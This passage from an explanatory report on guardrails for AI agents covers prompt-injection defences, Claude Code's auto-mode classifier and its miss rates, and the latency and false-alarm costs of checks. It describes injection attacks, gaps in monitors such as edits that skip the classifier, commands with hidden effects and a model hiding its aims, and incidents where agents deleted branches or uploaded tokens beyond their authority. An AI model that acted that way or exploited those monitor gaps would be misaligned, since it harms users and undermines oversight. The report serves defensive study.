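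The shop can reduce this risk by asking the customer to name the order and the problem before the assistant opens the ticket. The tool-result check can then compare the ticket with a specific request.

The model's resistance to attacks also matters. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task. Some later models are much more resistant. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence followed the fixed attack in one of 389 cases and adapted attacks in seven.

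A filter can do very little for such a model. PIGuard reduced successful attacks on Haiku from seven to three, but it also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 40 to 27 out of 57. For the shop, that would mean turning away a large share of honest customers to prevent a few attacks, although even one attack could be serious if it moved a lot of money.

Some capable models are less resistant. PIGuard reduced DeepSeek-v4-Pro's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%, and adapted attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases. The shop therefore has to test the filter and the model together, with attacks written for that combination.

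Ma and colleagues found that defences restricting what an agent can do with outside data, whatever that data contains, gave the strongest protection across all the models.

### Extracting only what the task needs

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) starts from the observation that tools often return more than an agent needs. An agent looking up a customer's email address might receive the whole contact record, including a comments field where someone has planted an instruction.

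Before an agent calls a tool, one method asks a language model what data it expects back, in what format and within what logical limits. For a delivery date, the answer might be a single date in year-month-day form, no earlier than the order date. After the tool runs, the language model extracts the data that fits this description and passes only that data to the agent.

This doesn't work well when the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarise, because the planted instruction is part of that text. For these cases, a second step gives the text to a language model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If the model tries to call one, the step removes the words that seem to have triggered the call. Otherwise, the text goes to the agent. This step can also delete legitimate requests, such as a polite request for a refund at the end of a customer's complaint, because they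 might trigger a call too.

Yu and colleagues tested the combination on AgentDojo with three open models. These are the results for the strongest of their three attacks:

| Model | Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 61.9% | 56.3% | 26.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Parsing and text check | 48.5% | 52.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 49.5% | 35.1% | 22.2% |
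| Llama 3.1 70B | Parsing and text check | 28.9% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 83.5% | 66.0% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Parsing and text check | 45.4% | 47.4% | 0.1% |

Using parsing and the text check together stopped nearly all attacks but cut Qwen's benign utility by almost half. The text check caused much of this loss, because Qwen often mistook normal data for a trigger and removed it. With parsing alone, Qwen completed 63.9% of ordinary tasks. Letting the parser read the whole conversation raised that to 72.2%, and the three attacks succeeded in about 0.9% of cases on average. The same change made Llama's results worse, so developers need to test it on their own model.

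The experiment used only fixed attacks, so it doesn't show how well the parser would work against an attacker who adapted to it. Yu and colleagues also point out a more basic gap. If an attacker plants a false email address for the person the user wants to pay, the parser lets it through because it has the right format and answers the parser's question. The agent then uses the correct tool but sends the money to the wrong person. In the shop, a fraudster could do the same with a bank account number for a refund.

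*SPILLWAY* (2026) handles one version of this with fixed rules, which need no language model. Its sanitiser replaces any claim that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account number. That would stop a common kind of payment fraud, but businesses sometimes change banks, so the shop would need another way to confirm a genuine change. Another rule removes text in the wrapper that a benchmark uses for its attacks, so a good score on that benchmark would be weak evidence that the sanitiser stops attacks written in other ways.

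### Answers too narrow to carry an instruction

A parser that can return any text might still pass on a planted sentence. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) prevents this by splitting the agent into a quarantined model, which reads the outside text, and a privileged model, which chooses the actions. The quarantined model can send the privileged model only restricted types of data, such as whole numbers and true-or-false answers.

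*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) uses a similar list for agents that browse the web. The main agent can ask for a true-or-false answer, a number within a stated range, a choice from fixed options, or a date. The shop's assistant could ask whether a ticket reports damage, how many items arrived broken and on what date. No answer in these forms can contain an instruction to refund another order.

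The answers can still be false. A ticket might cause the quarantined model to report damage when there was none, and the restriction would let "true" through. Debenedetti and colleagues describe the same weakness in isolated agents. Their example is a hotel listing that contains an instruction to recommend the hotel to everyone. The restriction stops the listing from giving the main agent a new task, but the user may still get a bad recommendation.

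Some tasks also need free text, such as a person's full name or the wording of a complaint. For these tasks, the system in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* shows the user the agent's question, the outside text and a proposed answer, which the user can approve, edit or reject. This could work for staff who use the assistant to process tickets. It suits a public support chat less well, because the outside text might contain another customer's private details and the user might be a fraudster.

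## When must the action itself be checked?

A refund on a stranger's order is wrong no matter what text prompted it, so an action check can stop it without detecting the planted ticket. The check can also stop mistakes that involve no attacker, such as confusing two orders. The shop needs this check most for actions that nobody can undo, such as a payment, a deletion or an email to a stranger.

### Fixed rules

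The simplest action check is ordinary code that compares the proposed call with written conditions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in Cedar, the company's language for such rules, that lets only a user named John process refunds, and only below $500. Cedar denies any call that no rule permits. The rules run outside the agent's code, between the agent and its tools (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026), so text that misleads the model can't change them.

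The shop could require that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the refund doesn't exceed the price, and that the money goes back to the card that paid. The last rule would stop a fraudster who plants a false bank account number, because the code wouldn't need to check whether the number is genuine.

Rules enforce exactly what someone wrote, including any mistakes. AWS describes the refund limit in its example as "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts under $500, so it would reject a refund of exactly $500. The rule also checks each call separately, so twenty refunds of $499 would all pass unless the shop's software kept a running total.

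People also write rules that are too broad. A sizable minority of OpenAI staff let the coding agent Codex run any command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

Many instructions can't be expressed as rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security instructions developers write for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with its built-in permission rules. An automated classifier estimated that the rules could fully cover 16.6% of the instructions, and human labels suggest the true share is lower. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which no permission pattern inspects.

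Rules can be narrower if software writes them for each task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model drafts the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A logic program checks whether each change would allow anything new. Changes that only tighten the rules take effect immediately, while the rest need approval. So even if a planted email misleads the drafting model, it can't give the agent a new power without approval.

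On AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of the changes needed approval. The protection depends on who approves them, since a developer can also set the system to approve everything.

### Comparing the action with the request

Fixed rules can't determine whether the customer wanted a refund or only asked how refunds work. A model can compare the proposed call with the conversation, though it may judge wrongly. Trębacz and colleagues write that this kind of review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity".

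*Think Before You Act* (2026) combines the two methods for customer-service agents. Code calculates facts such as dates and amounts from the records, and a separate model estimates the probability that the customer asked for the action. The action fails this second check only if that probability is 5% or less. The agent then gets feedback and can revise its proposal.

In tests on 50 airline tasks, the share completed in all three attempts rose for four of six models and fell for two. The design suits accidental errors better than attacks, because after two rejections the next proposal runs unchecked, so an assistant that kept proposing the same bad refund would get it through the third time.

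### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code edits files and runs shell commands. It originally asked the developer to approve most of these actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), developers approved 93% of the requests, and some developers turned the requests off.

Anthropic also describes incidents among its own staff. An agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Neither involved an attacker. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, meaning the agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised.

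Auto mode replaces most approval requests with two checks. A probe first scans each tool result for planted instructions. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning for the agent but leaves the text in place.

The other check applies when the agent proposes an action. Claude Code first applies the user's fixed rules, then lets most read-only actions and edits inside the project run. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model with two stages. The first stage gives a yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning.

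The classifier's instructions include more than twenty default reasons to block an action, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company or disabling logs. They also specify that the user authorises only what the request states, so "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. By the same standard, a customer who writes "please sort out my kettle order" hasn't asked for a refund.

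When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A false positive therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval.

Fixed rules still matter alongside a classifier. If a developer writes "don't push" (don't upload the code) in the conversation, Claude Code's classifier will block attempts to push. But Anthropic warns in its documentation that this instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, and recommends a deny rule to anyone who wants a "hard guarantee".

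### Withholding tool results from the classifier

The classifier receives the user's messages, the developer's standing instructions and all of the agent's tool calls except simple lookups. Claude Code removes the tool results and the agent's explanations, so an instruction planted on a web page can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent can't use its explanations to get an action approved.

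The classifier often doesn't need the missing text. Suppose a file instructs the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The classifier receives the proposed upload but not the file, and the upload is suspicious whatever prompted it. Anthropic also found that including tool results and the agent's messages made the classifier worse at detecting overeager actions, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to judge. Removing the user's messages as well lowered the miss rate further, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

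The drawback is that the classifier can't trace where a detail came from. If a customer asks for a refund on a cracked kettle and the assistant proposes refunding order 731, the classifier can't tell whether order 731 contains a kettle. The shop could check this with a few lines of code that look up the order.

Anthropic has since taken a similar approach. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code itself checks whether any such work exists and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of an upload is public. This gives the classifier the relevant fact without having it read the rest of the tool results.

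Codex's reviewer, by contrast, receives relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, and can look up missing information, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains. Such a reviewer could confirm what order 731 contains, but it could also be exposed to hostile text.

In tests by Trębacz and colleagues, the Codex reviewer blocked 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of injection cases in the three most serious categories. Attackers working for OpenAI still found ways to mislead it into approving commands. OpenAI and Anthropic used different test cases, so their results don't show which design is safer.

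### Actions that skip the check

Letting reads and project edits run without a classifier call saves time, and developers can usually reverse an edit using version history. But an agent may use an edit to do something the classifier would have blocked as a command.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode with 128 requests that were deliberately vague about which items to change or how much risk to accept. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 93 of them (36.8%) were project edits that skipped the classifier. Overall, auto mode missed 81.0% of unauthorised actions. Among the 160 actions the classifier judged, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

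Ji and colleagues chose requests that make consent hard to judge, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. But unchecked edits are a problem in any setting. Agents often edited files when the usual command was unavailable, and auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions in clean-up tasks.

The shop's order lookups also need a check, even though they change nothing, because they can expose another customer's address. A fixed rule that limits lookups to the logged-in customer's orders would prevent this with almost no delay.

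### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on tool calls from its own employees, on real overeager actions and on synthetic attempts to steal data.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

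The second stage reduced wrongful blocks from about 850 in 10,000 calls to about 40. But it also cleared some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught, so the miss rate on overeager actions more than doubled.

A miss rate of 17% in 52 cases means about nine misses, too few for a precise estimate. With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, a standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n) ≈ 9% to 30%.

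This range accounts only for random variation, not for how the cases were selected. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample is missing overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A check on refunds could make the same mistake if a customer approved one refund and the assistant then proposed another.

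Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for developers who had turned off approval requests, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully read each one.

### Comparing auto mode with human approval

By August, Anthropic had more evidence on how carefully people read the requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would become the default for individual and team plans from 14 August. Auto mode has since become the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

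The main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the tester had approved, and testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Another 110 would have got past both.

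People also became less careful as they worked, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live database. The experiment is still a strong warning to a shop that plans to have staff approve hundreds of refunds a day.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A model judged that 6.3% of those with human approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because developers chose their own mode and may have used human approval for riskier work.

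Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, which lowered its miss rate on these attacks from 12% to 7%. The new version also caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed in a separate set that Anthropic never received, so the improvement wasn't limited to known examples.

### No successes in 720 injection attempts

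Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test attacks that use planted instructions. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

This result is mostly due to the models themselves. With auto mode off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. An action check may do more for a less resistant model. In the same test, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated.

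Some risk may remain even though no attack succeeded. If the ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent trials than 720, and no successes in 72 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Ma and colleagues' results with tool-result filters showed that attacks can do much better when someone adapts them to the defence.

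Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, accepts that auto mode is better than repeatedly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He doubts that any version could stop an attack in which a software package's ordinary-looking setup instructions lead the agent to run a second, malicious package. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Later that month, Willison (2026) relayed a security researcher's report of a successful attack on auto mode that was not in the tested set.

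### When a command hides its effect

Willison's example works because the text of a command may not reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command reads. A classifier that receives only the conversation and the command can't distinguish the two cases.

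Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the project's own tool secretly damaged a file. With Claude Code's auto mode, harm still occurred in 62.7% of these tasks and in 14.8% of 682 tasks from a broader benchmark. The study used non-Anthropic models as both agent and classifier, so these figures don't measure the product Anthropic sells.

Their alternative runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, records what changes and gives a short report to the model that approves or blocks the command. If the model approves, the system keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the earlier state. When this check replaced the built-in classifier and the models stayed the same, the share of tasks harmed in Claude Code fell to 6.9% on the hidden-damage tasks and 10.0% on the broader benchmark.

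Making the check stricter would not have achieved this. Each of the 102 tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Wu and colleagues' own approving model blocked 61.8% of these twins without the report of effects and 1.0% with it.

A trial run works only if the system can undo the effects, and the shop can't reverse a payment by restoring a copy of its files. But the shop has less need for a trial run, because a refund call includes the order and the amount, which makes its effect much clearer from the text than a shell command's.

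### Harm that an action check can't detect

An action check doesn't cover the answer. The assistant can invent a returns period or write a threatening letter without calling any tool that would trigger the check, so the shop still needs an output check.

A check on the action also can't detect a permitted action taken for a bad reason, such as a refund for a kettle that the customer falsely reported as cracked. The order, the amount and the card are all correct, so the call passes every fixed rule. A model that compares the call with the request would approve it too, because the customer did ask for the refund.

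Trębacz and colleagues similarly warn that a model hiding its own aims could submit actions for review that look harmless.

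## What do checks cost in delay, computing and wrongly blocked work?

If the shop put a check at every point in its pipeline, customers would wait longer, the computing bill would rise, and the assistant would sometimes refuse honest customers' requests. The added wait depends mainly on whether the pipeline has to pause for each check's result.

### Blocking and parallel checks

Suppose an input check takes 150 milliseconds (ms) and the model takes 550 ms to produce its first text, which was the average in NVIDIA's small streaming test. A blocking check runs before the model starts, so the customer waits for both, 700 ms in all. A parallel check starts at the same time as the model. If the application shows nothing until the check has finished, the customer waits for whichever takes longer:

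wait = max(check time, model's time to first text).

Here that is 550 ms, so the check adds no delay. A check that took 900 ms would add 350 ms.

OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes both modes in the company's Agents SDK. In the default parallel mode, the model may use tokens or run tools before the check blocks the message. The wasted tokens usually matter little. If the check blocks 1% of messages, only about 1% of the model's answers are wasted.

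A tool that runs too early is a bigger problem. Most input checks will finish long before the model can request a refund, but an occasional slow one might take two seconds, and the shop could have sent the money by then. The shop could prevent this without delaying every answer by starting the model immediately but making the refund tool wait for the check's result. Customers would rarely notice the check.

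An output check adds delay because the application has to hold text back. If it releases the answer in batches, the first text appears after roughly

m + b/r + c,

where m is the model's time to first text, b is the number of tokens in a batch, r is the number of tokens the model writes per second and c is the check's time. At 50 tokens per second, a 200-token batch reaches the customer after 0.55 + 4 + 0.15 = 4.7 seconds, and a 50-token batch after 1.7 seconds. The complete answer arrives only about 0.15 seconds later than it would without a check, since the model keeps writing while the check reads earlier batches. The customer mostly spends longer looking at an empty screen.

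### Twenty tool calls

Delays add up faster in an agent. Suppose a task needs 20 tool calls, with an action check before each call and a tool-result check after it. At 150 ms per check, the checks add

20 × 2 × 0.15 = 6 seconds.

The agent can't avoid this by running the checks in parallel with its own work, because it needs each result before choosing the next step. It can save time by grouping lookups that don't depend on each other. If it requests them in four groups of five, and the checks within each group run together, the delay falls to 4 × 2 × 0.15 = 1.2 seconds.

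The shop could also reserve the slower checks for the calls that need them. Suppose only two of the 20 calls change anything, and only eight return text that an outsider could have written. Ten model checks would take 1.5 seconds, and fixed rules could cover the other 30 checks. Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide from a software vendor, puts pattern and rule checks at under 5 ms each, so these would add less than 0.15 seconds.

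### What published speed tests measure

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares specialist guard models, OpenAI's hosted moderation service and two general-purpose models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes its analysis as independent, but it did the work in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guard models.

Every model classified the same 7,232 prompts from three public datasets:

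| Dataset | Prompts | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | Prompts written by people and by AI |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | Real messages to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic |
| XSTest | 450 | 250 safe prompts, many with alarming words, and 200 unsafe ones |

To measure delay, Artificial Analysis ran 450 of these prompts through each model, one at a time, on NVIDIA's B200-class processors. It timed the models on the machine that ran them, so the results exclude network delay. OpenAI's service was the exception because it was available only through OpenAI's API.

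Sending one prompt at a time also leaves out queues. Suppose a single server takes exactly 150 ms per check, handles one check at a time and receives requests at random moments. If it is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average wait before a check starts is

ρ × 0.15 / (2 × (1 − ρ)) seconds.

With five requests a second, ρ is 0.75 and the average wait is 225 ms, so a 150 ms check takes 375 ms on average. With six requests a second, it takes 825 ms. Real servers process several requests together, which shortens the wait, but a busy shop still needs to test its checks at the load it expects on its busiest day.

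Testing one request at a time can also understate the value of better hardware. In *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard* (2025), NVIDIA's A100 processor was barely faster than the cheaper A10G on single requests, because one request couldn't use the A100's extra capacity.

Prompts are also only part of a pipeline's traffic. Artificial Analysis didn't score any answers, and it lists multi-turn conversations and tool calls among what future tests should cover. Its timings therefore come closest to the delay of an input check on a lightly loaded server.

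Wizwand's *Inference Latency on Multi-turn Adversarial Defense Latency Benchmark (inference)*, a compiled table of results, gives a rough range of delays. On A100 processors, it lists 4 ms for Meta's small detector Prompt Guard 2, 43 ms for Llama Guard 4, 64 ms for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and 125 ms for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3. The table isn't reliable enough for choosing between products, because it also lists an A100 for Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which Microsoft runs on its own servers.

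General-purpose models are much slower. A second Wizwand table, *Guardrail evaluation on Representative guardrail task ~1250 tokens*, lists 150 ms for a small specialised model and 2.8 to 6.9 seconds for models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Forty checks at 2.8 seconds each would add almost two minutes to the 20-call task.

### Models built for quick decisions

In autumn 2026, companies began to promote a type of model between these extremes. *How System One Models Like Jev Change Enterprise AI Architecture* (Waehner, 2026) describes Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI. Jev chooses from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, and attaches a probability, within a few hundred milliseconds. That is faster than a general-purpose model, but 40 checks at 300 ms each would still add 12 seconds. NVIDIA (2026) now promotes specialised hardware to reduce the delay of such models in agent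 security.

In *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026), the software company Red Hat compares Jev with its own guardrails on safety performance, cost and delay. Red Hat has an interest in the result, and the shop would need to repeat the comparison with its own messages before choosing either.

Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) shows how much a ranking can depend on the weight given to speed and cost. The website tested 21 systems on 534 general decisions, which were not specifically about moderation, and ranked Jev first. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Luna came eleventh, although it scored higher on intelligence (97 against 90) and on how well its probabilities matched the outcomes (90 against 83). Speed and cost made up half of the overall score, and 1,000 decisions cost $0.04 with Jev and $0.242 with Luna. A shop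 that could lose £30 on one bad refund might still prefer Luna, which costs about 0.02 cents more per decision.

Smith (2026) makes the same point in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, arguing that making a wrong decision faster isn't progress.

### What operators report

Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies, can screen prompts before they reach a customer's model. Radwan and Deschamps explain in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* that Cloudflare sends each prompt to several detectors at once, including Llama Guard 3 for unsafe topics and a separate detector for personal data. They write that the delay doesn't grow with the number of detectors, because it depends only on the slowest one.

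However, a larger group of detectors is more likely to include a slow one on any given request. If each of ten detectors takes longer than half a second once in every 100 requests, and the slow moments are independent, the share of requests that take longer than half a second is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

Cloudflare limits each analysis to two seconds, then proceeds with whatever detections have finished, so a prompt can reach the model without a verdict on its topic. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI instead recommends treating a review that times out as a refusal. Splunk suggests deciding for each check whether a failure should block the text. A check that removes personal data should stop the text if it fails, while one that adjusts the tone can let it through.

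Radwan and Deschamps write that Cloudflare designed the system to avoid noticeable delay and tested it under heavy load. But they publish no measured delay or error rate, so the two-second limit is the only figure a customer can plan with.

GOV.UK Chat is closer to the shop's assistant. It answers the public's questions from the British government's published guidance and can't take actions. *GOV.UK Chat*, a record from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a pattern check on each question and a second model call to check each answer. Users receive an answer only after it passes that second check, so they wait for the whole answer and then for the check.

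The developers considered checking the answer against each rule in a separate model call, but combined the rules into a single call to GPT-4o. *Output guardrails* (2024), their record of the decision, reports that one call used fewer tokens, took less time and was accurate in their tests, although a long prompt with many rules might be more prone to failure. By April 2026, according to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the check returned the numbers of the rules an answer had broken, so the developers can find out which rule causes the most trouble while still making only one call.

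The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) calls the balance between safety and a natural conversation an "ongoing tension", but gives neither the delay nor the false positive rate for the guardrails. Pal and colleagues published both kinds of figure for Uber's guardrail.

Other companies describe their designs without giving the numbers needed to judge them. ServiceNow, which sells software for service desks, runs a small classifier in parallel with the model and sends only flagged requests to a larger one. It calls the added delay "minimal" but gives no figure that a developer could use in a delay budget. *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where small classifiers select what a slower reasoning model will read. OpenAI sometimes lets the user continue while the reasoning model works, and steps in later if that model finds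 a problem.

### The computing bill

Checks that use a language model add tokens to every request. In *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, an engineer's test of NeMo Guardrails, checking both the input and the output raised the average request by 65%, from 656 tokens to 1,084, but added negligible delay. Other checks, such as Anthropic's activation probes, can require much less computation.

Prices for hosted models make it possible to estimate the bill. Vercel's *GPT OSS Safeguard 120B* lists a moderation model at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Suppose each check reads 1,250 tokens, including the written policy, and writes 100. A thousand checks then cost

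1.25 × $0.15 + 0.1 × $0.60 ≈ $0.25.

At that price, running an input check and an output check for each of a million customer messages would cost the shop about $500. The agent's 40 checks would cost about one cent per task.

When a customer is waiting, delay is likely to limit how many checks an agent can run long before cost does. On live traffic through Vercel's service, the model typically takes 0.3 seconds to start writing and then produces 389 tokens per second, so a 100-token verdict takes about 0.56 seconds. Forty verdicts run one after another would take about 22 seconds. A cascade reduces both delay and cost.

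### Why rare attacks make false alarms common

Suppose a million messages include 1,000 harmful ones, roughly the proportion of jailbreak attempts in the shop's example. A check that detects 90% of harmful messages and has a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 900 harmful messages and

999,000 × 0.001 = 999 harmless ones.

More than half of its flags are mistakes, even though it makes only one mistake per 1,000 harmless messages.

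| False positive rate | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 2% |

The shop receives a million messages in 100 days. At a 0.1% false positive rate, staff would have about 19 flags to review each day, which would take under 40 minutes at two minutes per flag. At 1%, they would have 109 flags and more than three and a half hours of work, almost all of it spent on innocent customers.

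Test scores can hide this difference because test sets usually contain far more harmful text than real traffic does. Artificial Analysis ranks models by F1, which combines missed harm and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of harmful items caught, FP the number of harmless items flagged and FN the number of harmful items missed. Take a classifier that catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It would score about 0.92 on XSTest, where 44% of the prompts are unsafe, and about 0.70 on ToxicChat, where roughly 7% are toxic. On the shop's million messages, it would score 0.03. The classifier performs identically in all three cases, and only the mix of messages differs.

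A simple percentage of correct decisions can be high even when harmful messages get through. NVIDIA recommends measuring the share of test interactions that comply fully with the developer's policies, along with delay and token use. If the test set resembled the shop's real traffic, an assistant with no check at all could score close to 99.9%, because nearly every message is harmless. The developer needs to measure the false positive rate and the miss rate separately.

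Measuring a very low false positive rate takes many harmless messages. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so a single mistake changes a model's result by 0.4 percentage points. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test of 3,000 harmless messages would produce no false positives about 5% of the time. The shop would therefore need to test at least 3,000 harmless messages without a false positive to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.1%.

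The 90% detection rate in the example may also be optimistic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, and the best was right 85.3% of the time. Young also scored public benchmark prompts separately from new attacks, because models may have seen the public prompts during training. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested 14 models on 79,331 samples. The best, with four billion parameters, caught 84% of the harmful content, while some larger models missed up to 75%, so choosing a bigger, slower model doesn't guarantee a lower miss rate.

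That second comparison treats detection as the most important measure because missing harmful content is riskier than a false alarm. This is reasonable for a service where one miss could lead to a suicide. It suits a kitchen shop less well, since the model will refuse most of the harmful messages the shop receives anyway.

Scores from different tests are also hard to combine. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the documentation for Mozilla.ai's collection of guardrails, lets users compare two scores only if the test conditions match, including the dataset revision.

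### False alarms over a long task

An agent gives a check many chances to make a mistake. If a check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, the rate Anthropic measured for Claude Code's auto mode, the chance that a task with 100 actions meets at least one wrong block is

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33%.

For a ten-action task, it is about 4%.

These figures assume that the errors are independent, which they often aren't. Over 100 such tasks, a 0.4% rate means about 40 wrong blocks. If the errors are independent, those blocks affect about 33 tasks, usually once each. If instead the check always misjudges one unusual kind of action, the same 40 blocks might fall on only four tasks, ten to a task. Most users would then have no actions wrongly blocked, but for a few, the agent couldn't do the job at all. Developers should therefore count the affected tasks as well as the blocked actions.

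### Mistakes in the rules themselves

Some false alarms come from badly written rules. *How do AI guardrails work*, by Lorikeet, a company that makes support assistants, describes checks that match a list of exact words. These add no delay from running a model, but they also match longer words that contain a listed one. A kitchen shop that banned "kill" would block every message that mentions a skillet. Rules for a language model can also be too broad. Lorikeet warns that a rule against answers in which the assistant "mentions phone" would apply to every answer about phones, when the developer only wanted to stop the assistant from giving out a phone number.

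GOV.UK Chat treats any string of 16 digits in a question as a bank card number. That is sensible for questions about government guidance, but the same rule would misclassify the shop's tracking numbers if its courier used 16-digit ones.

A check with an accurate classifier can still block the wrong messages if the code around it is wrong. In OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the code for the maths homework check triggers the block when the message is not homework, so a developer who copied it would let homework through and turn away real customers. Running a new check in log-only mode for a day would expose a mistake like this before the shop lost any business.

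### What a wrong block costs at each point

A wrong block at the input uses almost no computing, and the customer knows about it. GOV.UK Chat tells users when it has rejected a question for containing personal data, such as a phone number, so they can delete it and ask again. A stock refusal doesn't tell the customer what to correct, so the shop may have to pay a member of staff to answer the question, or lose the sale.

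A wrongly blocked document is harder to notice, because the customer still gets an answer. Before GOV.UK Chat indexes guidance, a filter removes whole categories of page that are likely to contain personal data or don't suit a chatbot, leaving about 100,000 of more than 700,000 pages. If the filter removes a useful page, users may get an incomplete answer without knowing it. The shop can find such gaps by keeping a list of blocked documents and searching it whenever the assistant fails to answer.

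Withholding a tool result can be worse, since the agent may need it to continue. This is why some of the detectors tested on AgentDojo made agents fail so many of their ordinary tasks.

The harm from wrongly blocking an action depends on what happens next. In OpenAI's toolkit, a check can skip the tool call and return a message to the agent, which can then try another way, or it can raise an error that stops the run. If a check wrongly blocks a call at step 90 of a 100-step task, the message might add one step, while the error could waste the previous 89. The application can also pause for a person's approval, save its progress and resume later. That preserves the finished work, but a customer who requests a refund at midnight may have to wait until morning for approval.

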